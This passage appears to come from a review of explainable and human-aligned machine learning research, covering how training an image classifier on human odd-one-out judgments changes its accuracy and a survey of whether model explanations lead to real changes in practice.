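Given three photographs from broadly different categories, the image classifier ViT-B chose the same odd one out as most people 36.1% of the time before this training and 67.7% afterwards. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. Only part of this gain came from the human judgments, because training ViT-B with the untransformed teacher already raised its score to 56.2%.

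The change also helped with other tasks. When networks classified pictures given one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These comparisons are with the original networks, so the teacher may again account for part of the improvement.

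Accuracy did not improve in the other 8 of the 40 cases. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that human judgments contain errors and contradictions, may vary between cultures, and depend on context that their method ignores. Training a medical network this way could make it rely less on a real sign of disease that people have not yet recognised. The method does not forbid any particular shortcut either, so a network could place horses close to other animals and still use a copyright tag to recognise them.

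### Explanations in working practice

Moshkovitz and colleagues claim that explanations rarely influence real workflows, and that people often discard them without taking meaningful action. They attribute this partly to research priorities. Of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, a language model classified 77% as proposing new methods and 11% as including user studies.

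Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners only partly supports the claim. Thirteen had trouble fitting explanations into their work, and fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality. But fifteen said explanations had helped significantly, and another eleven said moderately. People with good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and those who felt helped did not necessarily change a model. The survey therefore can't show how often explanations lead to corrections.

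They identify the obstacle more convincingly than they estimate its size. Most explanation methods don't specify what a user may change in response or how the change would be applied to the model. A doctor who recognises that the asthma rule is dangerous usually has no authority to retrain the model, while the developer who can retrain it may see nothing wrong with the rule.
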